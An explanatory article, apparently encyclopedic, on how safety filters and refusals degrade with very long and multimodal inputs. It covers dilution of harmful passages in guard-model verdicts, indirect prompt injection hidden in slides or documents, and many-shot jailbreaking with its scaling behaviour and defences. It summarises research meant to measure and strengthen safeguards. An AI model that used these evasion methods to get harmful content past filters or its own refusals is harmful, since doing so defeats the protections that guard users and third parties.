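# Security of very long context windows and multimodal models

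## How long and multimodal inputs reach a model, and where filters and monitors sit

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Early chat models could take in roughly three thousand words at a time. The leading models of late 2026 can take in several hundred thousand. They also accept images, and some accept sound and video.

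Companies that offer these models run safeguards that check inputs and outputs for signs of misuse or hidden instructions. Developers built most of them for short text. The security of long-context and multimodal models concerns how well these safeguards work when the input is as long as several novels, or is a recording instead of text.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words from a fixed list. According to Google's Gemini developer guide, *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on the vectors.

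The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. At Google's conversion rate, a window of a million tokens holds 600,000 to 800,000 words. The user's question is often a tiny part of that. The developer's standing instructions, tool descriptions, earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files and any web pages the model has fetched also count towards the total. The model receives all of this as one long sequence, although different people wrote different parts of it.

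### Attention, and learning from examples

To use such a sequence, the model has to work out which tokens bear on which. The mechanism for this is attention. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe it as weighing the parts of the input by matching "queries" against "keys". Each token yields one vector of each kind. When the model processes a given token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token available to it, which gives each of those a score s. It then converts the scores into weights:

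weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The model averages the tokens' contents in these proportions and carries the result forward.

Because the attention weights sum to one, every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose exp(s) for one important token is 1,000 times as large as for each of the others. The important token receives half of the weight when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.1% when there are a million. Real models do better than this because they run many such calculations in parallel in each of many layers, and training can make them score a relevant token higher by far more than a factor of 1,000. Current models can often pick a single sentence out of a very long document, but the margin by which they must score relevant tokens above the rest grows with the length of the input.

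Models also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. A model given five labeled product reviews will usually label a sixth following the same pattern, because attention lets the earlier examples shape the next output. A long context window has room for thousands of examples, compared with a handful in a short one. This helps with ordinary work, but many-shot jailbreaking also exploits it.

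### How pictures, sound and video become tokens

A modality is a kind of input, such as text or audio. For each modality other than text, a multimodal model typically has an encoder, a neural network that turns the raw input into vectors. A common type of image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small square patches and produces vectors from them. An audio encoder does something similar with short slices of a recording. Jain and colleagues divide the process into three steps: encoders turn each input into vectors, a fusion step combines the vectors from different modalities into a joint representation, and a decoder produces the output from that representation.

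This process doesn't require converting a picture to text, so a text-only filter can't check an image or a recording unless another program first captions or transcribes it.

With video, the service also has to choose which frames to pass to the model. By default, Google samples one frame per second and includes the soundtrack. Video usually runs at 24 or 30 frames per second, so most frames never reach the model, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail.

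The provider's published rates show how much of the window a video takes up. Google's *Media resolution* lists rates for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models of 70 tokens per video frame at the default setting, 280 at the high setting, and 25 per second of audio. At the default setting, a second of video with sound therefore takes 70 + 25 = 95 tokens, and an hour takes 95 × 3,600 = 342,000. At the high setting, a second takes 305 tokens and an hour takes 1,098,000, slightly more than the whole window of a Gemini 4 model.

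Google's guides differ slightly on token counts. The video guide lists 66 or 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second of audio, which changes the hourly totals by about 5% at most. For planning, Google rounds to 100 tokens a second by default and 300 at high resolution, and says a million-token window holds three hours of video at the default setting or one hour at high resolution. The limit also depends on the service. Google caps video with sound at about 45 minutes per request for developers who use Gemini through its toolkit for mobile and web apps.

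Audio on its own takes fewer tokens, at 90,000 an hour, but that is still far more than a transcript would need. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour, which is about 13,000 tokens of text. The remaining tokens represent what a transcript leaves out, including tone, background noise and music.

Some newer Gemini models can also work in what Google calls agentic mode, in which the model looks through the video's timeline and loads only the transcript, frames or audio it needs for the question. Google estimates that an hour-long lecture of about 1.08 million tokens might then use only 108,000. This saves money but makes checking harder in one respect, because a filter that runs before the model starts can't predict which parts of the video the model will load.

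### What the leading models accept

Context windows have converged on about a million tokens. Google lists an input limit of 1,048,576 for its Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic lists a million for its current Claude range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give about a million for recent models from Meta and DeepSeek.

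| Models | Context window, in tokens | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon (Google) | 1,048,576 | text, images, PDFs, audio, video |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1 million | text, images |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 | text, images |
| Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 1 million | text, images |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (DeepSeek) | up to 1 million | text, images |

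The models differ much more in the modalities they accept than in context length. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input for all its current models, and the OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek models in the table also accept both. Only the Gemini models are omni-modal, meaning that they read text, images, audio and video together. Research on attacks also concentrates on images, so its findings about them are much firmer than those about audio or video. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved images or video, 9 involved audio, and only 4 were specifically about video.

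### One request and its safeguards

A user might upload a 90-minute recorded lecture and a 300-page PDF to an omni-modal model and ask a question about them. At Google's default rates, the lecture takes 513,000 tokens. The PDF, at 560 tokens a page, takes another 168,000, and the question might take 20.

The first safeguard is refusal, which developers train into the model before release by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. Refusal adds nothing to the cost of running the model and applies to every input the model reads, but it is unreliable. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn to monitoring in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) because, in their view, current training techniques are not robust enough to be the only protection. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise reports both automated checks meant to block harmful responses and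 training against attempts to get round the safeguards.

The request next reaches an input filter, a classifier separate from the main model that can block the request before any answer goes out. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests, while Mythos 5, which is available only to a limited group, does not. The developer Simon Willison observed that Fable 5's classifiers intervene often enough that Anthropic added ways to notify customers and to pass the request to another model automatically. For the lecture, an input filter would have to process about 681,000 tokens, most of them images and sound.

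A probe can run while the main model reads the input. It is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. These activations are vectors that the model computes anyway, so a probe needs far less compute than a second language model reading the same text.

Once the model begins to answer, an output filter checks what it writes. The answer is normally much shorter than the input, so there is less to search. But an answer can look harmless without the question. A list of quantities and temperatures, for example, could come from a recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous. Some providers therefore use an exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the input and so must still process the long input.

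The last safeguard is review after the exchange is over. Providers can search their records for patterns that no single request reveals, and can warn or suspend the accounts responsible. In November 2026, Google Cloud introduced a label that lets a company reselling access to Gemini attach an anonymous identifier for each of its users, so that Google can trace a violation to one person instead of penalising the whole company. This review depends on records. OpenAI offers some business customers an arrangement under which it retains no data, which presumably leaves much less to review.

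### Who the attacker is

Two kinds of attack recur in this field, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developers trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or an image. If the lecturer in the example had hidden an instruction to the model in one of the slides, the person who uploaded the recording would probably never know.

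Prompt injection is possible because the model receives all its input as one sequence. An instruction in a slide and an instruction from the user both arrive as vectors, and the model can rely only on its training to determine which to follow.

Most of the safeguards above work better against jailbreaks than against planted instructions. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects may miss a planted instruction to forward a document, since forwarding documents is a normal request. The request is an attack only because it came from someone with no authority to make it. Suspending accounts does not help much either, because the account belongs to the victim.

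### Error rates, and why most flags are false

Three measures recur in the experiments. Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that a filter catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. A filter that catches 95 of 100 harmful inputs has an unsafe recall of 95% and a miss rate of 5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter wrongly flags. A typical classifier gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both unsafe recall and the false positive rate. Where harmful and harmless requests look alike, no threshold separates them well. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because a request for help with an attack closely resembles the questions people ask when they defend a network.

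The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. When researchers measure it on a complete system, it depends on several safeguards. If a filter misses 20% of attacks and the model would comply with 10% without the filter, 2% succeed overall, provided that the attacks that get past the filter are no better than the rest at defeating refusal. The overall rate is higher when one feature of the input, such as its length, weakens both the filter and refusal. A low rate can also mislead when attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

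Recall and the false positive rate still leave out how rare harmful requests are, and this matters a great deal in practice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 requests the filter will probably catch the harmful one. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 99,999, which is about 100. So about 100 of every 101 flags are false. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

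share of flags that are correct = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

which in this case comes to 0.94%. Better recall hardly helps: a filter that caught every harmful request would raise the figure only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to nearly 9%. For half of all flags to be correct, the filter could afford only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless requests.

This is why a provider cannot keep lowering the threshold until no attack gets through. A service with 10 million requests a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day, and if it blocked every flagged request, it would turn away about a hundred legitimate users for each attacker. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the heaviest weight when they set their thresholds. Any remedy for long or multimodal inputs must keep false alarms just as rare. For a request like the recorded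 lecture, its success depends on whether the safeguard can find the harm in so much input and whether it detects the same content as the model.

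## Dilution: why filters miss harmful passages in long texts

A filter can flag a harmful paragraph on its own but miss the same paragraph inside a 100-page report. Dilution is this drop in detection as harmful content becomes a smaller share of the input. It is the main reason filters made for short text fail on long text.

Length also causes failures that are separate from dilution. A filter that is itself a language model can't read past the end of its context window, which is often much shorter than that of the model it protects. Even within the window, a filter trained only on short messages may behave erratically on long ones. These failures would occur even if every sentence of the input were harmful. In ordinary use the two problems occur together, because adding harmless text both lengthens the input and shrinks the harmful share. A longer window or training on longer texts may fix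 a length failure, but dilution requires some way to restore the harmful passage's weight in the filter's decision.

### Fifteen filters at 250 to 32,000 words

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the two effects experimentally. They took short passages, some harmful and some harmless, from 17 public safety benchmarks and placed each one in neutral Wikipedia text to make texts of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. The passage appeared at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They ran 15 filters (13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting) on the resulting 30,400 texts. For comparison, they made another 8,800 texts in which a harmful passage repeats until it fills the whole length, so the harmful share stays at 100% as the text grows.

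With harmless filler, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. In the paired comparison, it fell from 76% to 25% with filler and from 85% to 67.5% with repetition. So about 18 points of the 51-point loss would have occurred without dilution, and the filler accounts for the other 33.

That split is rough. Repetition also gives the filter hundreds of chances to detect the harm, which probably hides some of the recall lost to length. But a text that repeats one paragraph 300 times is unusual input, which may have lowered recall. Still, recall rose with the harmful share of the text. The filters caught 74% of cases when the passage made up at least half of a user's prompt, and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%.

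The filters differed enormously. The table shows seven of them, with all figures in percent.

| Filter | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless texts passed, 256 words | 32,768 words | Unreadable verdicts, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84 | 81 | 69 | 81 | 80 | 6.5 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92 | 87 | 50 | 67 | 78 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88 | 80 | 33 | 85 | 95 | 0 |
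| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78 | 37 | 17 | 86 | 54 | 36 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 56 | 9 | 7 | 93 | 99 | 0.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 14 | 0.1 | 84 | 57 | 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41 | 7 | 0 | 96 | 100 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points. It was the largest filter in the test, with 20 billion parameters, but size doesn't explain much of the difference between filters. PolyGuard has 7 billion and came second, while LlamaGuard4 has 12 billion and was among the worst. A good score on short text doesn't predict a good score on long text either. Six filters caught between 84% and 92% of harmful passages at 256 words, but between 0.1% and 69% at 32,768 words. ShieldGemma's zeros may be mostly due to texts too long for its underlying model, Gemma 2, which has a context window of only about 8,000 tokens.

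Four filters often stopped giving readable verdicts. At 32,768 words, the test could not interpret between 6.5% and 40% of their replies as either "safe" or "unsafe". Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error, so the filters seem to raise many false alarms when they have often stopped classifying. If a live service let such requests through, an attacker would only need to make the filter give an unreadable reply, but if it blocked them, it would turn away ordinary users with long documents. The problem can be much worse on some inputs. One filter, YuFeng-XGuard, gave unreadable replies to 88% of prompts that contained long runs of example dialogues, because the examples diverted it from its task.

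The other 11 filters all passed more of the harmless texts at the greatest length than at the shortest. They were more likely to label longer texts "safe", whatever the texts contained. An operator who watched only the false alarms would think the filter was improving.

All these texts are artificial, which limits what the results can show about real documents. The researchers had screened the Wikipedia filler with several filters and removed anything that one of them flagged, so little of the text around the harmful passage was ambiguous. A passage dropped into unrelated articles also differs from a harmful section of a coherent report. Filler on the same topic as the passage raised recall by roughly 2 to 4 points, which suggests that coherence matters somewhat. The overall pattern held across types of filler. When the researchers put 800 passages into real chat logs, source code or Chinese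 text, the recall of six filters still fell by 41, 35 and 33 points respectively. Length is a bigger limitation, because the longest texts come to about 44,000 tokens, or some 4% of a million-token window.

### From attention to the verdict

Because attention weights sum to one, harmless tokens take weight from harmful ones. Suppose that a harmful passage has 100 tokens and that each of them has an attention score 3 above that of every other token. Since e³ is about 20, each harmful token weighs as much as 20 ordinary ones. In a text of n tokens, the passage holds this share of the attention:

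share = 100·e³ / (100·e³ + n − 100)

The harmful passage's share of attention falls from 83% in a text of 500 tokens to 0.2% in a text of a million, although neither the passage nor its scores have changed. To get half of the attention in the longer text, the passage would need a lead of 9.2 in score over the other tokens.

Models often give much of their attention to a token that carries little information, usually the first one. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing half of the total attention to a sink does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because many more tokens must share the rest.

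In six of the filters, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the last token of the input, where the filter computes its verdict, gave to the harmful passage. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5. The simple formula above predicts a factor of about 20, so attention falls less in real filters than in the example. The filter then computes one score for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and the higher score determines the verdict. The lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six filters, and in several of them "safe" ended up scoring higher for many harmful texts. In the texts that repeated the harmful passage, attention to it did not fall, and the lead showed no general decline.

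Attention and recall could decline together without one causing the other, so the researchers also tested the effect of hiding parts of the text. On texts of 8,000 words or more, the six filters caught 48% of harmful passages. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, recall rose to 70%. When they hid the passage and left the same amount of filler visible, recall fell to 24%. The gain therefore came from keeping the harmful passage, since shortening the text alone lowered recall. Because the filters still flagged 24% of the texts with the harmful passage hidden, some of their catches in long texts may be false alarms that happened to land on a harmful text.

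A model calculates attention in parallel units called heads. The most relevant 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all attention to the harmful passage. When the researchers multiplied by eight the attention that a selected 5% of heads gave to the passage, recall rose by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had no benefit. This is good evidence that attention affects the verdict, but the gain was a small part of the recall that the filters had lost.

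The best measurements near a million tokens come from a different task, finding the one document in a collection that answers a question. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 91% to 1%, and the model's success rate fell from 96% to 0.2%. On the same test, the success rate of Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training, fell from 95% to 16%. This task differs from judging whether a text is harmful, and the small model had trained on only 256 documents at a time. Still, dilution clearly keeps getting worse beyond the lengths that the filter experiment covered.

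### A pull towards "safe"

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five filters on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without a few Wikipedia paragraphs attached. Many services attach retrieved text like this to help a model answer. Adding five paragraphs changed 11% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single paragraph had most of the effect, and ten did only slightly more damage, so the researchers doubt that length is the main cause.

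They suggest instead that harmless, informative text pulls the verdict towards "safe". In support, they found that the same kind of attachment mostly corrected mistakes when the question was harmless but sounded dangerous.

Dilution and a general tendency to label texts "safe" probably both contribute to the misses, with dilution mattering more as texts get longer. Dilution can explain why verdicts changed most after the first added paragraph, since that paragraph reduces the question's share of the input the most. A 20-token question is all of the input when it stands alone, 7% after one 250-token paragraph, and 0.8% after ten. But dilution alone wouldn't make filters more lenient towards harmless questions, while a general tendency to label texts "safe" would. That tendency would also explain why 11 of the 15 filters in the longer experiment passed more harmless texts as length grew, but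 it would not easily explain why recall kept falling all the way to 32,768 words.

### Where the harm is, and how much of it there is

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) studied how the position and prevalence of harmful content affect detection. They gave three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for two of the models.

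As harmless sentences were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models missed more of the harmful sentences and a larger share of their flags were wrong. They balanced these two errors best when about a quarter of the text was harmful. When half was harmful, they found more of the harmful sentences but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well, even when they picked the wrong ones. A monitor that only had to estimate the amount of abuse in a long thread might therefore do better than one that had to locate it.

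Harm was harder to detect when it was expressed indirectly. On single sentences, before any dilution, Qwen-2.5 caught 89% of explicit hate speech and 69% of implicit hate speech.

The evidence on how the position of harmful text affects detection is mixed. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best with harmful sentences in the first third and worst with those in the last third, although one model did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets. Chen and colleagues found that harm in users' prompts was easier to detect at either end than in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. At 32,768 words, recall at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%, and most of its advantage disappeared. When the filters judged a model's answers, they did best with harm at the start.

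The results may disagree because one task was to list every harmful sentence and the other was to give one verdict on a whole text. Either way, attackers can choose where to put a harmful passage, so recall averaged over all positions makes a filter look safer than it is.

### Sharpening attention

If some heads still score the harmful passage above its surroundings, a defender can stretch the difference. The method is to divide the attention scores by a number below one, called the temperature, before turning them into weights. At a temperature of 0.3, the lead of 3 in the earlier example becomes a lead of 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the passage's share among a million tokens rises from 0.2% to

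100·e¹⁰ / (100·e¹⁰ + 999,900) ≈ 69%

The result depends heavily on the original lead. With a lead of 2 instead of 3, the passage gets only 7% of the attention at the same temperature. Sharpening also increases attention to whichever passage scores highest, harmful or not. Suppose the harmful passage has a lead of 3, and the text also contains a harmless 100-token passage with a lead of 3.5, perhaps from the history of a poisoning case. After sharpening, the harmless passage gets 78% of the attention and the harmful one 15%.

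In their experiments, Chen and colleagues sharpened only the heads that had consistently favoured the harmful passage, between 1% and 10% of the total. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines unsafe recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Six unmodified filters had an average F1 of 40 out of 100 at 32,768 words. Sharpening 5% of the attention heads at a temperature of 0.3 raised it to 52, and the best setting tested, 10% of the heads at 0.5, raised it to 56. With a setting chosen in advance for each filter and length, the average gain over five test sets was 12.6 points. PolyGuard, which was already robust, gained only 1.3 points, while NemotronGuardV2 gained 28.

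This version processes about 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single run, because the filter first reads the unmodified text and usually reads it again if the first verdict is "safe". It also requires access to the filter's internals, so it suits organisations that run their own filter or use one with public weights.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried a related idea in their retrieval model, sharpening attention more strongly as the collection grew. At about a million tokens, this raised the success rate from 0.2% to about 17%. The right document's share of attention rose about tenfold, but only to 1.9%.

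### Splitting the text into pieces

Chunking avoids most of the dilution by splitting a long input into pieces and classifying each one separately. A harmful passage of 75 words makes up about 15% of a 512-word piece, however long the rest of the document is. The simplest way to combine the results is to flag the whole text if any piece is flagged.

Chunking worked better than sharpening. At 32,768 words, Chen and colleagues used it to raise the average F1 from 40 to between 76 and 78, and the results differed little between pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. On the shortest texts, filters did slightly worse with chunking than without it. With settings chosen in advance for each filter and length, the average gain over the five test sets was 21.8 points. The two weakest filters gained about 40 points, and PolyGuard gained nothing. Chunking also works with any filter, including one that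 a company can use only through someone else's service.

Chunking processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single run at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768. Part of the increase comes from the initial run on the whole text, which the researchers kept. Most of the rest presumably comes from the filter's instructions, which are repeated with every piece. But token counts overstate the extra computation for very long texts. In ordinary attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, while with pieces of a fixed size it grows only in proportion to the length. For a million tokens, chunking without the initial run could need less computation than one run over the whole text, and the pieces can run in parallel.

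Splitting a text into segments creates another weakness, because a harmful passage may fall across a boundary. *PromptLocate* (2025), a method for locating planted instructions, searches groups of segments because an instruction can span several, leaving too little in some of them to trigger a detector. It also retrains its detector on segments instead of whole inputs. Overlapping the segments helps too, but requires more processing. None of these measures helps when no single segment contains the harm, a problem covered in the section on harmful requests spread over many passages.

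### False alarms from many pieces

The more serious difficulty is that every piece is another chance to be wrong. A million tokens are about 750,000 words, or 1,465 pieces of 512 words. If a filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% on each piece, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one piece of a harmless text is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁶⁵ ≈ 77%

A filter that looks excellent on short messages would therefore block about three in four harmless texts of this length. To bring the share of harmless texts blocked back down to 0.1%, it could wrongly flag only about one piece in 1.5 million.

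Larger pieces give a filter fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but they bring dilution back. The table shows this tradeoff for a million-token text. The recall figures are plain averages over the 15 filters at each length, and they are two or three points lower than the averages in the paired comparison. The false alarm figures assume that each piece, whatever its size, has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm.

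| Words per piece | Pieces | Chance of flagging a harmless text | Average unsafe recall at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2,930 | 95% | 73% |
| 1,024 | 733 | 52% | 61% |
| 4,096 | 184 | 17% | 44% |
| 16,384 | 46 | 4.5% | 31% |
| 32,768 | 23 | 2.3% | 23% |

No row in the table is satisfactory. Even in the last row, the filter flags 23 times as many harmless texts as it would if each were a single short message, and it misses most of the harmful passages.

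In practice, a filter's errors aren't independent. A crime novel might trigger the filter dozens of times, while a cookbook might never trigger it. This clustering reduces the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, but the same people, such as doctors or novelists, have their texts flagged repeatedly.

Chen and colleagues split texts into 512-word pieces and found that the average false positive rate of six filters rose from 14% for 256-word texts, which fit in one piece, to 35% for 32,768-word texts, which make 64 pieces. With 64-word pieces, the rate rose from 22% to 75% over the same lengths.

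The starting figure of 14% is probably too high for ordinary use, because some of the harmless passages come from benchmarks that deliberately include innocent requests that sound dangerous. The increase is more informative because it comes from the filler. If the errors were independent, going from 14% to 35% over 63 extra pieces would imply a false positive rate of about 0.4% per piece of Wikipedia text. At that rate, a filter would flag a harmless million-token text more than 99% of the time. Several filters had already screened the Wikipedia text, so ordinary documents may well produce more false positives.

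The F1 scores greatly understate how much false positives would matter in practice, because harmful texts made up 58% of the main test set but are rare in real traffic. On that set, chunking with the tuned settings raised the average false positive rate from 17% to 29%, and sharpening raised it to 22%. On the two other sets that included harmless texts, sharpening lowered the rate, which makes it more attractive than its smaller F1 gains suggest.

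A filter may also flag more text as harmful when it sees each passage out of context. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave Llama 3 comments from a toxicity dataset one at a time, it classified 37% of them as toxic, but the dataset's labels marked only 11% as toxic. When they gave the model many sentences together, the share it flagged was much closer to the labeled share.

Detectors of planted instructions face the same trade-off. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on synthetic papers, résumés, email threads and code changes, most of them thousands of tokens long. Two detectors flagged every document, clean or not, and another two flagged none. The most promising, PIShield, had no false positives but missed between 13% and 85% of the attacks, depending on the type of document. With only 100 documents of each type, its true false positive rate could still be about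 1%.

A provider can set a stricter threshold for longer texts, which lowers recall, or send each flagged piece to a second, more accurate classifier. If the second classifier rejects 99 of every 100 false alarms, independently of the first, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless million-token text falls from 77% to about 1.5%. That is still 15 times the 0.1% rate at which about 100 of every 101 flags were false, assuming as before that one request in 100,000 is harmful.

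## How long contexts weaken a model's own refusals

When a filter misses a harmful request in a long input, the main model can still refuse it, but long contexts make refusal less reliable too. A prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests can teach the model to comply. A long document next to a harmful request can also make the model more likely to answer the request, even if the document contains no such examples. As their context grows, some agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search or email) refuse less, while others refuse more.

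### Many examples of compliance

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a harmful question of their own. Researchers already knew of versions with a handful of examples, but hundreds fit only once context windows grew longer in 2023. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old.

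On Claude 2.0 the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers to dangerous requests was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest prompt length tested. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers.

The attack seems to exploit ordinary learning from examples. Anil and colleagues found that with more examples, performance on unrelated tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, improved along the same kind of curve as the attack's effectiveness. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and took fewer examples to jailbreak. The similar curves don't prove that the mechanism is the same, but if it is, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without also damaging the model's useful ability to learn from examples.

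### What training changed, and what it didn't

Anil and colleagues measured the attack by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer. A loss of 5 means a probability of 0.7%, and a loss of 1 means 37%. The loss shows progress towards a jailbreak long before any attempt succeeds. On every harmful task they tested, the average loss followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

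loss = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the loss's starting level, α determines how fast the loss falls as the attacker adds examples, and the loss can't fall below K.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which of these terms training changes. Let C be 16, α be 0.5 and K be 0, and suppose that the attack works once the loss falls to 1. Then 16/√n must equal 1, so the attacker needs 256 examples. If training doubles C to 32, the attacker needs four times as many, or 1,024. At 270 tokens per example, the prompt grows from 69,000 tokens to 276,000, which still fits in a million-token window. Doubling C again would raise the requirement to 4,096 examples and 1.1 million tokens, which is too long for that window.

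Changing α or K would have a much larger effect. With C still at 16, halving α to 0.25 would raise the requirement to 65,536 examples. Raising K to 3 would keep the probability of a harmful answer below 5%, no matter how long the prompt is.

In the experiments, training mainly raised C, without changing α or K much. This was true of ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, and of training against the attack itself, in which the model learned to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten examples. Such training might protect a model with a small, fixed context window, but windows have grown, and attackers can lower C again by combining this attack with other jailbreaks.

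Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model. In one case this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. According to Anil and colleagues, the modification in that case was a written warning placed before and after a prompt containing 205 examples. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%.

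The 2% figure therefore measures the effect of the warning, not how well a classifier would choose the prompts that need one. Long runs of example dialogues can disable a classifier too, as happened with the filter YuFeng-XGuard. Anil and colleagues also did not establish how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later reduced the effect of additional examples in the prompt by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing attacks that end in a proper refusal. They also tested sanitisation, which removes from the user's text the special markers that show who is speaking. An attacker must then imitate the markers, so half of the attacks in the training data used imitations. Ackerman and Panickssery think this is why their training worked when Anthropic's had not.

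With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model gave acceptable answers to about 55% of one set of harmful questions, and the fine-tuned model to 98%. On a test that tried to make the model insult the user, fine-tuning raised the share of acceptable answers from about 4% to at least 97%. Sanitisation alone was nearly perfect on harmful questions but prevented fewer than half of the insults. It may have worked partly because the model was too small to make sense of the imitation markers.

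These prompts all fit into 8,192 tokens, under 1% of a modern window. The fine-tuned model's loss on one set of questions still fell slowly as the number of examples grew. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They suggest training on longer attacks might help but didn't test this.

### Newer models and examples with images

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested seven multimodal models with up to 12 harmful examples made of images, text or both. With 12 image examples, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 52% on GPT-5.4 and from 20% to 56% on Gemini 3.5. With text examples, it rose from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5. The attack also used adversarial perturbations, and stronger ones raised the success rate, so examples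 without them would probably be less effective. Twelve examples take up very little of a modern context window, so recent models can be vulnerable even without a long one, though a long window gives the attacker room for more examples.

Harmless examples counteract harmful ones. When only two of eight image examples were harmful, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 17%, about the same as with no examples, compared with 44% when all eight were harmful. Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating each example as evidence about which of two behaviours, safe or harmful, the model should adopt. In simplified form,

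log-odds of harmful behaviour = b + u·h − v·s

where h and s are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples, u and v are the average weights of each, and b is a negative starting value that safety training makes more negative. If training doubles the size of b, the attacker needs twice as many harmful examples to reach even odds, instead of the four times in the invented power law above. In both models, training that changes only the starting point delays the attack.

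The examples do not all seem to have the same effect. On GPT-5.4, the first four image examples raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, and the last four raised it by 8.

### Long documents around a harmful request

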